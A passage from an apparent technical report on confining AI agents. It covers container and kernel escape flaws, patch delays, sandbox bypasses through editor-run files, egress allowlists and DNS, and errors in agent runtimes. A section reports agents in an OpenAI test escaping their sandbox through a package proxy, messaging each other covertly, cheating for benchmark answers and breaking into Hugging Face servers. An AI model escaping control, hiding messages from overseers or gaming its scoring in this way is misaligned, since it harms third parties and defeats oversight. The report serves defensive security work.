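Some of the extra rights had a legitimate purpose. Network scanning tools need to build and read raw packets, so developers granted the necessary capabilities, but to the whole container, where the agent could run anything. Every agent also ran its commands as root. Pasquini and colleagues suggest putting the few tools that need such rights in a second container that accepts only a narrow set of requests and never runs arbitrary code.

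The containers that failed had a direct connection to something more powerful, such as the control socket or an unprotected service. The capabilities were probably not the main problem, since STRIX gave its container two extra network capabilities and the researchers still found no reliable way from it to the host. Artemis also kept the researchers off the host, but they could take the access keys for its model provider. They could reach secrets in 11 of the 12 agents, often because developers had put the part that holds the keys in the same container as the part that runs commands.

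Seven of the agents also checked the model's commands against rules, for example to stop attacks on government websites. These checks made no difference once the attacker's own code was running, because they applied only to the model's requests and not to what the processes in the container did. PicoClaw's limits have the same weakness.

Deleting the container does not always remove the attacker. PentestGPT kept its settings in storage that persisted between runs, and the agent's commands could write to it. A harmful change to those settings took effect again whenever the owner started a new session.

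A household assistant has little need for raw packets or privileged mode, so its owner can confine it more tightly than these agents. The seven-out-of-nine result covers only one demanding kind of software, so it is not an estimate for agents in general. But the control socket and the writable settings folder are just as dangerous in a household assistant, and people add them for convenience there too.

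### Rootless containers and user namespaces

With a user namespace, the kernel maps root inside a container to an ordinary account outside it, so code that escapes has only that account's rights. Docker has supported this mapping since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default. Even with it on, the Docker daemon still runs as root, so access to its control socket is just as dangerous.

In rootless mode, Docker runs both the daemon and the containers inside a user namespace, without root's powers on the host. An attacker who reaches the control socket then gets only the rights of the account that runs the daemon. On a personal computer, this may not help much if that is the owner's account, which usually holds the documents, browser sessions and login keys. The owner gains more by running the agent and its daemon under a separate account.

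Rootless mode also weakens some of the other protections. It does not support AppArmor, according to Docker. Resource limits work only with the second version of control groups and systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. If either is missing, Docker ignores the limits. Even when both are present, an ordinary account can usually limit only memory and the number of processes. If Docker was already on the machine, the old daemon keeps running as root until the owner turns it off.

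A more serious drawback is that user namespaces expose more of the kernel. A process that creates one receives a full set of capabilities inside it, even if an ordinary user started the process. It can then mount some kinds of file system and configure a private network, so it can call kernel code that only root could reach before. These capabilities do not cover the host's own disks and network, but a flaw in the newly reachable code could give the process control of those too. Pasquini and colleagues mention a 2022 kernel flaw as a possible way out of containers, and ordinary users could exploit it on systems that let them create user namespaces.

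Docker's default seccomp filter therefore stops programs inside a container from creating new namespaces. Ubuntu can also restrict them on the host through AppArmor, but this can interfere with an agent's own sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confines its commands with a user namespace and may be unable to start them when this restriction is on. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a rule that allows namespaces for that one service, and describes lifting the restriction for the whole host as a fallback that weakens security.

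Rootless containers are a good choice on a device that gets kernel updates promptly. They are a weaker choice on an old board whose kernel nobody updates, because using them protects against a misused daemon but lets ordinary programs reach more of the kernel's unfixed flaws. The owner can avoid much of that exposure by allowing user namespaces only for the container service and keeping Docker's default filter on inside the containers.

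## Kernel and container-runtime flaws, and slow patching

An attacker in a container can take over the host even if the owner has avoided every risky Docker setting, because the attacker's code calls the same kernel that enforces the container's limits. Namespaces, capabilities and user IDs are records in the kernel's memory, and code that exploits a kernel flaw to change them can gain root on the host. For this reason, *Container Security*, a Portland State University course page, describes containers as "a convenience boundary, not a security boundary".

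Flaws in the container runtime can also allow an escape. A runtime such as runc normally has root privileges on the host while it sets up a container, and an attacker who can influence the setup may be able to misuse them. Once the container is running, runc has mostly finished its work, but code inside the container can exploit a kernel flaw for as long as it runs. An updated runc is used the next time a container starts, while a kernel update normally takes effect only after the device restarts.

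### Three flaws in runc

The runc flaws of November 2025 let a misleading file link direct runc to the wrong file. Sarai (2025) explains where each mistake was in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*.

CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc hides sensitive kernel files from a container. runc covers them with the container's own empty device file, and if an attacker has replaced that file with a link, the container gets write access to a different kernel file. Every known version of runc had this flaw. CVE-2025-52565 is a nearly identical flaw in how runc sets up the container's terminal, and dates back to a test release of version 1.0.

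CVE-2025-52881, also in every known version, lets an attacker redirect runc's writes. For example, runc has to write a label that puts the new process under AppArmor's or SELinux's rules, and if that write goes to a harmless file instead, the rules never apply. Other redirected writes can crash the host or give the attacker control of it. The maintainers had only partly fixed a related flaw from 2019. They knew this kind of attack was possible and were still working on a fuller fix when researchers reported it.

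CVE-2025-52881 also lets an attacker get around defenses against the other two flaws. Without it, Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks CVE-2025-31133, and SELinux's default policy should block CVE-2025-52565. User namespaces offer better protection because root inside the container then lacks permission to write to the kernel's files. Rootless containers also block most of the redirected writes.

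All three attacks need a container with custom mounts, which can come from an untrusted image or from the build file in a stranger's project. An injected message alone is therefore not enough, but a coding agent could create such a container by downloading a project and building it on the owner's machine.

Vendors received the details on 16 October 2025, and fixed versions came out on 5 November. Ubuntu's notice of its own fixes, *USN-7851-1* (2025), is dated 4 November. The maintainers no longer support version 1.1 or older, so a device still running one of those versions depends on its distributor for a fix. Sarai found similar flaws in two other runtimes, crun and youki. In the 2026 FOSDEM talk *path safety in the trenches*, the speaker called this kind of mistake an "incredibly common problem even today".

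### The kernel flaws

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file that they only have permission to read. The kernel keeps this copy in an area of memory called the page cache and gives it to other programs that read the file. If the file is a program that runs as root, the attacker can become root. Containers built from the same image can share cached files, so code in one container could alter a program that another one runs.

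Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a logic error in the kernel's interface for encryption functions. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, any local user could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. The error had been in the kernel since 2017. The security company Theori reported it on 23 March 2026, the developers fixed it on 1 April, and Theori made it public on 29 April. By 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of actively exploited flaws, according to Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026).

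Dirty Frag is a pair of Linux kernel flaws, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. One is in IPsec, which encrypts traffic for some VPNs, and the other is in RxRPC, a protocol for a little-used distributed file system. An advisory titled *Dirty Frag* dates them to January 2017 and June 2023, and notes that the RxRPC flaw does not require a user namespace. Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, had planned to publish on 12 May 2026. LWN's *Dirty Frag* reports that the embargo broke early and Kim released a working exploit before any patch existed. On the day of disclosure, 7 May, Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) only explained how to block the affected modules, which are optional parts of the kernel, and updates followed later.

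Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) became public six days after Dirty Frag. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (James, 2026) describes it as a separate logic error in the IPsec code that already had its own patch and that an attacker could exploit without precise timing. *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (Stanescu, 2026) lists kernel version 5.4 as unaffected and version 5.15 as affected. The error therefore probably entered the code between late 2019 and late 2021.

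The nf_tables flaw, CVE-2026-23111, is in the kernel's firewall code and does not involve the page cache. Debian's *CVE-2026-23111* traces it to an inverted check. When the kernel abandoned a change to the firewall's rules, its count of what was still using them became wrong. It could then keep using memory it had freed, which an attacker could exploit to become root. Debian lists kernels as old as the 5.10 series, from 2020, as affected. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack needs a user namespace, which most desktops let ordinary programs create. Docker's default filter blocks programs from creating one, so the attack should fail inside a container unless the owner has switched the filter off or granted extra network rights.

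CVE-2025-39964 is a timing error in the encryption interface that Copy Fail also used. Two simultaneous writes could mix their data and leave the kernel's records inconsistent. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-39964* describes the danger only as a crash or corrupted results, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-39964* (2025) rates its severity 3.3 out of 10. The fix lets only one program write at a time. It was public by 13 October 2025, and Debian's update followed a month later, according to Rapid7's *Debian* (2025). CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 18 September 2026, according to MITRE's *crypto*, the official record. OSV's *CVE-2025-39964* (2025) now rates its severity at 7.8. An owner who installed only high-scoring fixes would have skipped this one for most of a year.

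### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when a device installs it. The kernel's developers published the fix for the nf_tables flaw on 5 February 2026. The security company FuzzingLabs published the first working exploit on 16 April, 70 days after the fix, and Exodus Intelligence published a full description on 8 June, 123 days after the fix. A device with a patch gap of 60 days had the fix before any exploit was public, while one with a gap of 100 days was open to a published exploit for 30 days.

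Even the first 70 days were not entirely safe, because anyone could read the one-line fix and a capable attacker could have worked out the flaw from it. Owners had much less time to patch other flaws.

| Flaw | Fix in the main kernel | First public exploit | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| nf_tables | 5 February 2026 | 16 April | 70 |
| Copy Fail | 1 April 2026 | 29 April | 28 |
| Open vSwitch flaw (CVE-2026-64531) | 24 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 |
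| Dirty Frag | After the exploit | 7 May | None |

The Open vSwitch dates come from SecPod, a security company. The flaw is in code that connects virtual networks.

These figures also make patching look faster than it is, because few people install the main kernel directly. Copy Fail's 28 days were no use to many device owners. On the day the flaw became public, the kernel series before 6.18 still had no fix, according to a post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026). Red Hat released its patches five or six days later.

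Ubuntu was quicker. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that Ubuntu sent out an update the same day to block the faulty module. Its automatic updates install a new kernel within 24 hours of release, but someone still has to restart the machine. People who want an assistant to answer messages at any hour have a reason to delay the restart.

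No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly small boards and smart-home hubs get kernel updates. They probably get them more slowly than ordinary Linux computers, because many run a kernel modified by the chip or board maker, so each fix has to pass through at least one more company. For example, on 7 May, *CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail")* (2026), a notice from the broadcast-equipment maker Lawo, had instructions for the company's Ubuntu servers but only a promise of information for a product with its own embedded Linux. One notice from a maker of professional equipment is weak evidence about home devices.

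Old operating systems are a clearer problem. Debian 11's standard 5.10 kernel is still listed as vulnerable to the nf_tables flaw. The release also offers a fixed 6.1 kernel, but the owner of an old board has to know about it and switch to it, and the board's hardware may not work with it. Fixes can be late on current systems too. In October 2026, Ubuntu and Red Hat had not yet fixed a flaw that Anthropic had exploited to run commands as root on some servers, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026).

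### More flaws, and faster exploits

AI tools have made it faster to find kernel flaws and write exploits. A blog post, also titled *Dirty Frag*, reports that Theori's AI tool located Copy Fail within an hour. InfoQ (2026) quotes the security researcher Casey Ellis, who thinks Theori turned to AI "because the math now favours it". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that an intern at the security company STAR Labs, doing their first kernel work, used AI to find a flaw that had been in the network code for years. The intern's own account, STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), credits AI with quick iteration but describes it as "still lacking in reasoning ability". People also still find flaws without AI, as Kim did when he found Dirty Frag by reading the code.

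The change may matter more for exploits. In *Do Containers Still Contain?* (2026), the security blogger raesene describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a published account of a kernel flaw called CIFSwitch. An exploit was already public, but it only gave an ordinary user root access on a host. Raesene asked for one that would break out of a container and gave the model virtual machines for testing. The model succeeded in two hours for $13. Raesene did not have the programming skill to do this by hand. The result covers a single flaw, and the model had a working exploit to start from, but an attacker targeting slow-patching devices would usually have one too.

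The total number of flaws is a poorer guide. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. The kernel project gives an identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, and many of these bugs don't help an attacker inside a container. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-64036* (2026) describes a flaw that requires two special rights that Docker does not normally grant. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-63813* (2026) describes a crash in one particular file system, mostly when the disk is nearly full. Other flaws are in drivers for hardware that a given device does not have.

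Nobody has sorted the whole list by how useful each flaw is for container escape. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* tracks a much shorter list of named flaws with public exploits. But a short list can omit serious flaws, since CVE-2025-39964 looked like a minor crash for eleven months.

### Are containers still a security boundary?

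Depthfirst concludes from its count that containers "are no longer a security boundary". It argues that all containers on a host depend on one kernel, that distributions are slow to pass on fixes, and that AI models can write an exploit as soon as a flaw is public. In August 2026 Depthfirst announced a container-escape flaw it had found, which was still unfixed in the latest Ubuntu release at the time.

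Some of the companies making this argument profit from it. Depthfirst sells AI-based security, and Edera, which sells stronger isolation, used the Hugging Face break-in to promote a session called *Containers Don't Contain*. But others with no such product to sell have reached similar conclusions. Raesene would not rely on a container at all if an attacker might run code inside it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* agrees that containers don't contain, and warns that user namespaces may make things worse.

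Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "security boundary". Aqua Security's *Container Isolation* uses Microsoft's definition, a logical separation between the code and data of different security domains. A container can meet that definition and still have too many flaws to rely on.

Huon (2026), in *Surviving the surge of new Linux LPE*, gives the most detailed reply, arguing that ordinary hardening stops most of the recent exploits long enough to install a patch. Huon works for Synacktiv, which also sells security services. Linux loads hundreds of optional modules on demand, and several of the flaws were in modules that most devices never need. An administrator can wait until a device has started and loaded the modules it uses, then block any more from loading until the next restart. Programs that need a missing module will then fail, sometimes with misleading error messages.

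An owner could have closed the published routes for each of these flaws before a new kernel arrived:

| Flaw | Measure | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Block one encryption module | A few programs that cannot do the encryption themselves |
| Dirty Frag | Block the IPsec and RxRPC modules | Some VPNs and one distributed file system |
| Fragnesia | Block the IPsec modules | Some VPNs |
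| nf_tables | Stop ordinary programs creating user namespaces | Some sandboxes, including that of OpenAI's Codex |
| CVE-2025-39964 | Block the encryption interface | Programs that rely on it |
| CVE-2026-64564 | Remove the container's right to send raw packets | Some network tools |

The last of these is a container escape from August 2026. *CVE-2026-64564* (fourie, 2026) confirms that the exploit needs the right to send raw packets, which Docker grants by default. OpenClaw's optional sandbox now removes that right along with the others.

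Some of these measures also protected against flaws that nobody had announced yet. People who blocked the modules in response to Dirty Frag were already protected from Fragnesia when it appeared, and from DirtyClone in June (Stanescu, 2026, *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*). Where the encryption interface is a separate module, anyone who had blocked it because of CVE-2025-39964 would also have been safe from Copy Fail.

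Other defenses gave less protection than they seemed to. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a test in which rootless containers stopped the published Copy Fail exploit from gaining rights on the host. But a user namespace does not prevent the write to the page cache, so a different exploit might still alter files that other containers use. Huon's advice to restrict the programs that let users become root is also limited, because an attacker can look for another program to alter.

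A system-call filter helps only if it blocks the calls that an exploit needs. In a forum post comparing sandboxes, also titled *Dirty Frag*, the exploit gained root in a container with its filter on. The author reports that it could read a password file and some details of the host, among other things. This is a serious failure, but it does not prove full control of the host.

Depthfirst's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Most of the published exploits don't work against a container that has few privileges and runs on a host that loads few kernel modules and restarts promptly after updates. But this defense depends on an attentive owner, and many weakly secured devices don't have one. If such a device runs an agent that reads strangers' messages, its owner should assume that hostile code in the container can reach the host.

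Depthfirst recommends microVMs for untrusted code, though virtual machines have also had escape flaws, including PwnEscape, which Cybernews reported in *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. An owner whose board can't run a microVM could still put the agent on a separate device that holds nothing valuable and give the agent accounts that are easy to revoke.

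## Sandbox bypass through trusted programs and permitted network services

A sandbox bypass can work even on a fully patched kernel, because the attacker doesn't need to break any rule the kernel enforces. Most of the evidence on bypasses comes from coding agents, which often run on a developer's own computer in a sandbox lighter than a container.

### Sandboxes around a single command

On Macs, several coding agents use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The agent runtime starts each command under a profile, a list of rules about the files, network connections and system services that the command may use. The kernel enforces the profile on the command and any program it starts.

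On Linux, the usual tool is bubblewrap, a small program that uses namespaces, as containers do. It gives a command a file system containing only folders the agent runtime has chosen, some of them read-only, and can block network access entirely. Landlock, a kernel feature, instead lets a process give up some of its own rights to files without needing root. Neither the process nor anything it starts can get those rights back. On newer kernels, Landlock can also restrict network connections by port number, but not by site. Landlock was added in Linux 5.13 in 2021, so Debian 11's standard 5.10 kernel does not have it.

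TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a draft scale that scores a sandbox's enforcement from 0 to 4. Landlock and namespaces score 3 because the kernel enforces them and a process cannot undo them, while a proxy setting that a program can ignore scores 1.

Sandbox enforcement, however strong, covers only the command and its descendant processes. The user's editor and its extensions, the Docker daemon and the browser all run outside the sandbox, with at least the user's privileges.

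Agents also differ in what they restrict. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compared three coding agents in February. Cursor let commands read the whole disk but write only in the project folder, and it blocked the network by default. Anthropic's Claude Code limited reading and writing to the project folder and sent network traffic through a proxy that checked its destination. Google's Gemini CLI offered five Seatbelt profiles of differing strictness.

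Wide read access is dangerous even when the sandbox has no network access. A command can print a login key, and the agent runtime, which is outside the sandbox, then sends the printed text to the model.

Anthropic publishes its sandbox software, and other companies use it with their own rules. GitLab, a service for storing and building code, runs its agents inside the sandbox and lets them write to the working folder and a temporary one. The only personal folder GitLab lists as blocked from reading is the one for login keys. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because the machine doesn't allow user namespaces, the agent runs without it and a warning appears in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make the job fail instead.

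### Files that trusted programs act on

A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, but developers' tools take instructions from some of the files there, such as which program to start when somebody opens the project. For years this was fairly safe, because people wrote those files and other people reviewed them.

In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven findings on Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a Google code editor with a built-in agent.

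| Agent | What went wrong | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran the project's copy of Python after the agent had changed it | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected version-control settings under their usual folder name only | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Commands in a settings file that the agent could write ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
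| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had added to the project | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control socket | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A command on the list of safe commands could do more than read | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile allowed everything that it did not forbid | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

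The first four all involve a file that the agent was allowed to write. Cursor's version-control flaw shows how hard it is to list every file that a sandbox must protect. Git, which most developers use to track changes, keeps its settings in a folder inside the project, and those settings can name a helper program for Git to run. Cursor's sandbox stopped the agent from editing that folder, but its rules did not cover settings kept under another name, which Git allows. When Cursor's Git extension scanned the project, it ran the helper that the agent had chosen.

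Google said it downgraded the two Antigravity reports because the flaws were hard to exploit. An attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. This requirement does limit attacks, but only weakly, because people often use coding agents to look through projects that strangers wrote.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched. Only three companies make the four tools, so Google must be one of them, for Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues give one advisory for the control-socket flaw in all three products but do not describe each maker's change, so owners should check their own version.

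Pillar Security, the researchers' employer, sells software that tracks which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them, so it has a reason to stress this kind of attack. Still, the makers accepted all seven reports, and Pasquini and colleagues had independently found the same fault in PentestAgent, where the writable settings folder was in a container.

Cohen and colleagues suggest several fixes. An agent runtime could ask for approval whenever the agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. This again depends on a complete list of such files, and they write that a list of forbidden things is "always one entry short". The editor could instead run its helpers under the same restrictions as the agent's commands, so that even an altered copy of Python could do no more than the agent itself. That deals with the cause, but some extensions need wider access to work,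 and outside developers write many of them.

These attacks are also hard to notice because the editor may not run the file until after the agent has finished its task. A monitor that watches only the agent's process will record nothing unusual.

### What an egress allowlist checks

An egress allowlist names the destinations a sandboxed program may contact, and a filter outside the sandbox checks each connection against it. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the filter can usually read little more than the site's name, which the program itself supplies when it connects.

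Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* how this works in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service that runs AI-written code in microVMs. The filter runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't change it. It reads the requested name before opening the connection, checks the name and the numeric address against the customer's rules, and passes ordinary encrypted traffic through without decrypting it.

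A filter of this kind does not verify the name it receives. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox may be able to reach other sites through techniques such as domain fronting. Because many sites share front-end servers, a program can name a permitted site when it connects and then request a different one inside the encrypted traffic. A filter that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the owner then has to trust the filter with everything the agent sends, including its passwords.

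The filter and the software that makes the connection must also interpret a name the same way. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that they did not in Claude Code versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89, so a specially written name could pass the filter as a permitted site while the operating system connected to a different one.

DNS lookups can also leak data. Before a program connects to a site, it sends the site's name to a DNS server to get the numeric address. This query can carry data out of the sandbox because it eventually reaches whoever runs the DNS server for that name. According to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), Docker's sandbox product for agents applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded every DNS lookup.

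Amazon's sandbox for agents' code had a similar gap in a mode that was supposed to block network access. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes how the security company BeyondTrust used DNS lookups to send data out of the sandbox and commands into it. The amount an attacker could steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. Amazon replied that it allowed the lookups intentionally, and told customers who need full isolation to use a different mode and filter DNS lookups.

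### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In all of these cases, the filter let through something its owner had not meant to allow, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had deliberately allowed.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in containers with no direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI hosted itself and that fetched packages from the internet for them.

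The trouble had started in May, during training, when some agents had tasks that depended on files they could not reach. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to any address they chose. In this kind of attack, called server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to make a connection that the outsider could not make directly. Artifactory had fewer network restrictions than the agents, whose own restrictions stayed in force.

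OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to get through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents took Artifactory offline. OpenAI then removed a shared credential, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through another flaw in Artifactory.

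On 9 July, one agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got past them through Artifactory, the permitted proxy.

Once online, the agents looked for ExploitGym's answers on Hugging Face. They found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and combined them with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed data files. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

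According to the blogger Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July.

Artifactory also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart in separate sandboxes. They left one another messages in it, first as files and later, after the rebuild, as folder names. The messages let an agent reuse a route or a password that another had found, which probably explains much of the attack's speed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Greenblatt and two other investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices,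 according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026).

The agents continued because they were mistaken about how they would be scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already cheated to get the answers they needed. They had read that the scoring would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include.

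This incident is a poor guide to how often a household agent would behave this way, because the agents had orders to attack software, ran with reduced safeguards and mostly used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its public products could cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold. But a human attacker who has hijacked an agent could use a flawed proxy in the same way, regardless of the model's own tendencies.

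The TechRadar article argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. The shared credential supports this, since it helped agents use the message board and later gain administrator rights. But several of the flaws in Artifactory were unknown even to JFrog, and a package proxy needs some internet access to work, so a careful administrator could well have allowed that access. Downloading the packages in advance and disconnecting the proxy before the tests would have been safer, though less convenient.

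### An allowlist grants what its entries can do

GitLab (2026) points out that any system that runs code behind an allowlist, including ordinary build servers and hosted sandboxes, has the same structure. If an agent is allowed to contact a service that can contact other machines, the agent may be able to reach those machines through it. An allowlist in effect permits everything its entries can be made to do, which the list does not show.

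For example, the owner of a single-board computer might allow an agent to contact only a smart-home hub and a code-hosting site. The hub can switch every device in the house on or off and may have its own connection to the manufacturer's servers. The code-hosting site accepts uploads, so an agent with a suitable login can publish private files there without contacting a forbidden address. Anthropic similarly warns about agents that hold broad credentials for a permitted site.

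Some lists of permitted destinations include the host. GitLab's sandbox always permits four destinations, one of which is a name that containers use for the host machine. The agent may then be able to reach a service on the host that accepts requests without a password, as it could in AIRecon. The extreme case is Docker's control socket, which the agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach.

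Code can escape a sandbox through a permitted service even if that service has no serious flaw of its own. In October 2026, the security startup AIR described a way out of Vercel Sandbox that relies on how servers check digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that code in the sandbox sends a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, the server sends a request containing the stolen data to a machine that the attacker controls. Vercel's filter detects only the sandbox's connection to the approved site.

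AIR's technical chief, Niv Hoffman, said that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Two months earlier, Tuttle had written on Vercel's own blog that a sandbox's boundary includes "every intentionally permitted destination", and had given the example of a package service turned into a relay.

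Vercel and Docker both keep credentials outside the sandbox and have a proxy on the host add them to approved requests, so the agent can use a key without being able to read it. This design is sound as long as the proxy sends each key only to its intended destination. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, in Docker Sandboxes versions 0.43.0 up to 0.55.0, a change to a third-party add-on could redirect keys to destinations the user had never approved. The microVM around the agent could not prevent this because the proxy itself sent the keys. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

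Owners can limit access to an approved site without removing it from the list. Tuttle recommends opening access to a package site while trusted set-up code runs and closing it before the agent starts. A filter that decrypts traffic can also permit one operation on a site and refuse the rest, such as letting an agent submit results but not read other people's. Neither measure would have stopped AIR's attack if the approved server had to stay on the list.

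### Errors in the agent runtime

The agent runtime is a trusted program outside the sandbox. It controls which commands run in the sandbox, which run on the host and which need the user's approval, so an error there can remove the sandbox's protection.

Codex CLI had an error in its list of safe commands, which could run without approval. The list included a Git command that normally only displays information but can also write files or start other programs when given certain options. The runtime checked the command's name but not its options.

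Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2026-22708. Cohen and Fogel explain that an agent could change environment variables without asking the user, and those variables could make a permitted command harmful. The runtime checked each command separately, without accounting for what earlier commands had changed.

Slides from a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference (2026) list 15 reported flaws in the command checks of coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Only two of the 15, both in Claude Code, had received a CVE number, the identifier that most security scanners look for. An owner who updates an agent only after a scanner's warning would have missed the other 13.

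Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors systematically in OpenClaw. They started with the 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the faulty source code. Twelve were critical and 134 were of high severity. The researchers sorted the flaws into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
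|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters trusted instructions or stored memory | A folder's name becomes part of the standing instructions |
| Tool and skill execution | Untrusted data changes which file, command or add-on the runtime uses | Part of a message runs as a command |
| Permission and isolation | An action reaches beyond its limits | A link in a permitted folder leads to a forbidden one |
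| Network and communication | The runtime contacts the wrong address or reveals secrets | A log contains a password |
| Authentication and authorization | The runtime obeys a caller without checking their rights | A stranger's request changes a user's settings |

The most common fault, with 77 cases, was an authorization check that a caller could bypass. In several other cases, an attacker could manipulate the agent or obtain secrets without sending the model anything harmful, so a model that refused every dangerous request would not have helped.

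The researchers then built ClawAudit, a set of rules for two existing programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, that search source code for likely flaws without running it. They wrote the rules using 229 advisories from before April and tested the rules once on the 217 later ones. They counted a flaw as found if the program flagged anything in a file that the developers changed to fix it.

| Program | Found with its standard rules | Found with ClawAudit's rules added |
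|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules did badly mainly because they were written for ordinary web applications. Semgrep's rules missed all 15 flaws in which the runtime followed a misleading file link, while ClawAudit's flagged 13 of them. ClawAudit's rules also flagged 9 of the 10 flaws in which an attacker could change something between the runtime's check and its use. Both kinds of flaw are old, and runc has had them too.

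The counting method probably overstates ClawAudit's performance. A warning about an unrelated line in the right file counts as a success, so a set of rules that produces many warnings will score some successes by chance. On the complete OpenClaw code of June 2026, ClawAudit gave 3,473 warnings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. The researchers examined 25 warnings from each, and only three in each sample (12%) matched the fault that the rule described.

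The true share of correct warnings may be even lower, because the researchers spread their samples across the rules, and the rules that gave the most warnings produced no correct ones. All six correct warnings came from a few narrow rules. A developer could run those rules regularly, but checking thousands of warnings by hand would be a lot of work for a small project.

ClawAudit also missed many flaws caused by incomplete lists of what is forbidden. It flagged between 38% and 50% of them, because code with an entry missing from a list looks the same as correct code. Antigravity's Seatbelt profile, Cursor's protection of Git settings and OpenClaw's early list of folders that a container could not mount all had this kind of flaw. Searching the source code more thoroughly is unlikely to find many of these flaws, which is another reason to prefer a list of what is permitted.

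### Who has to fix a bypass

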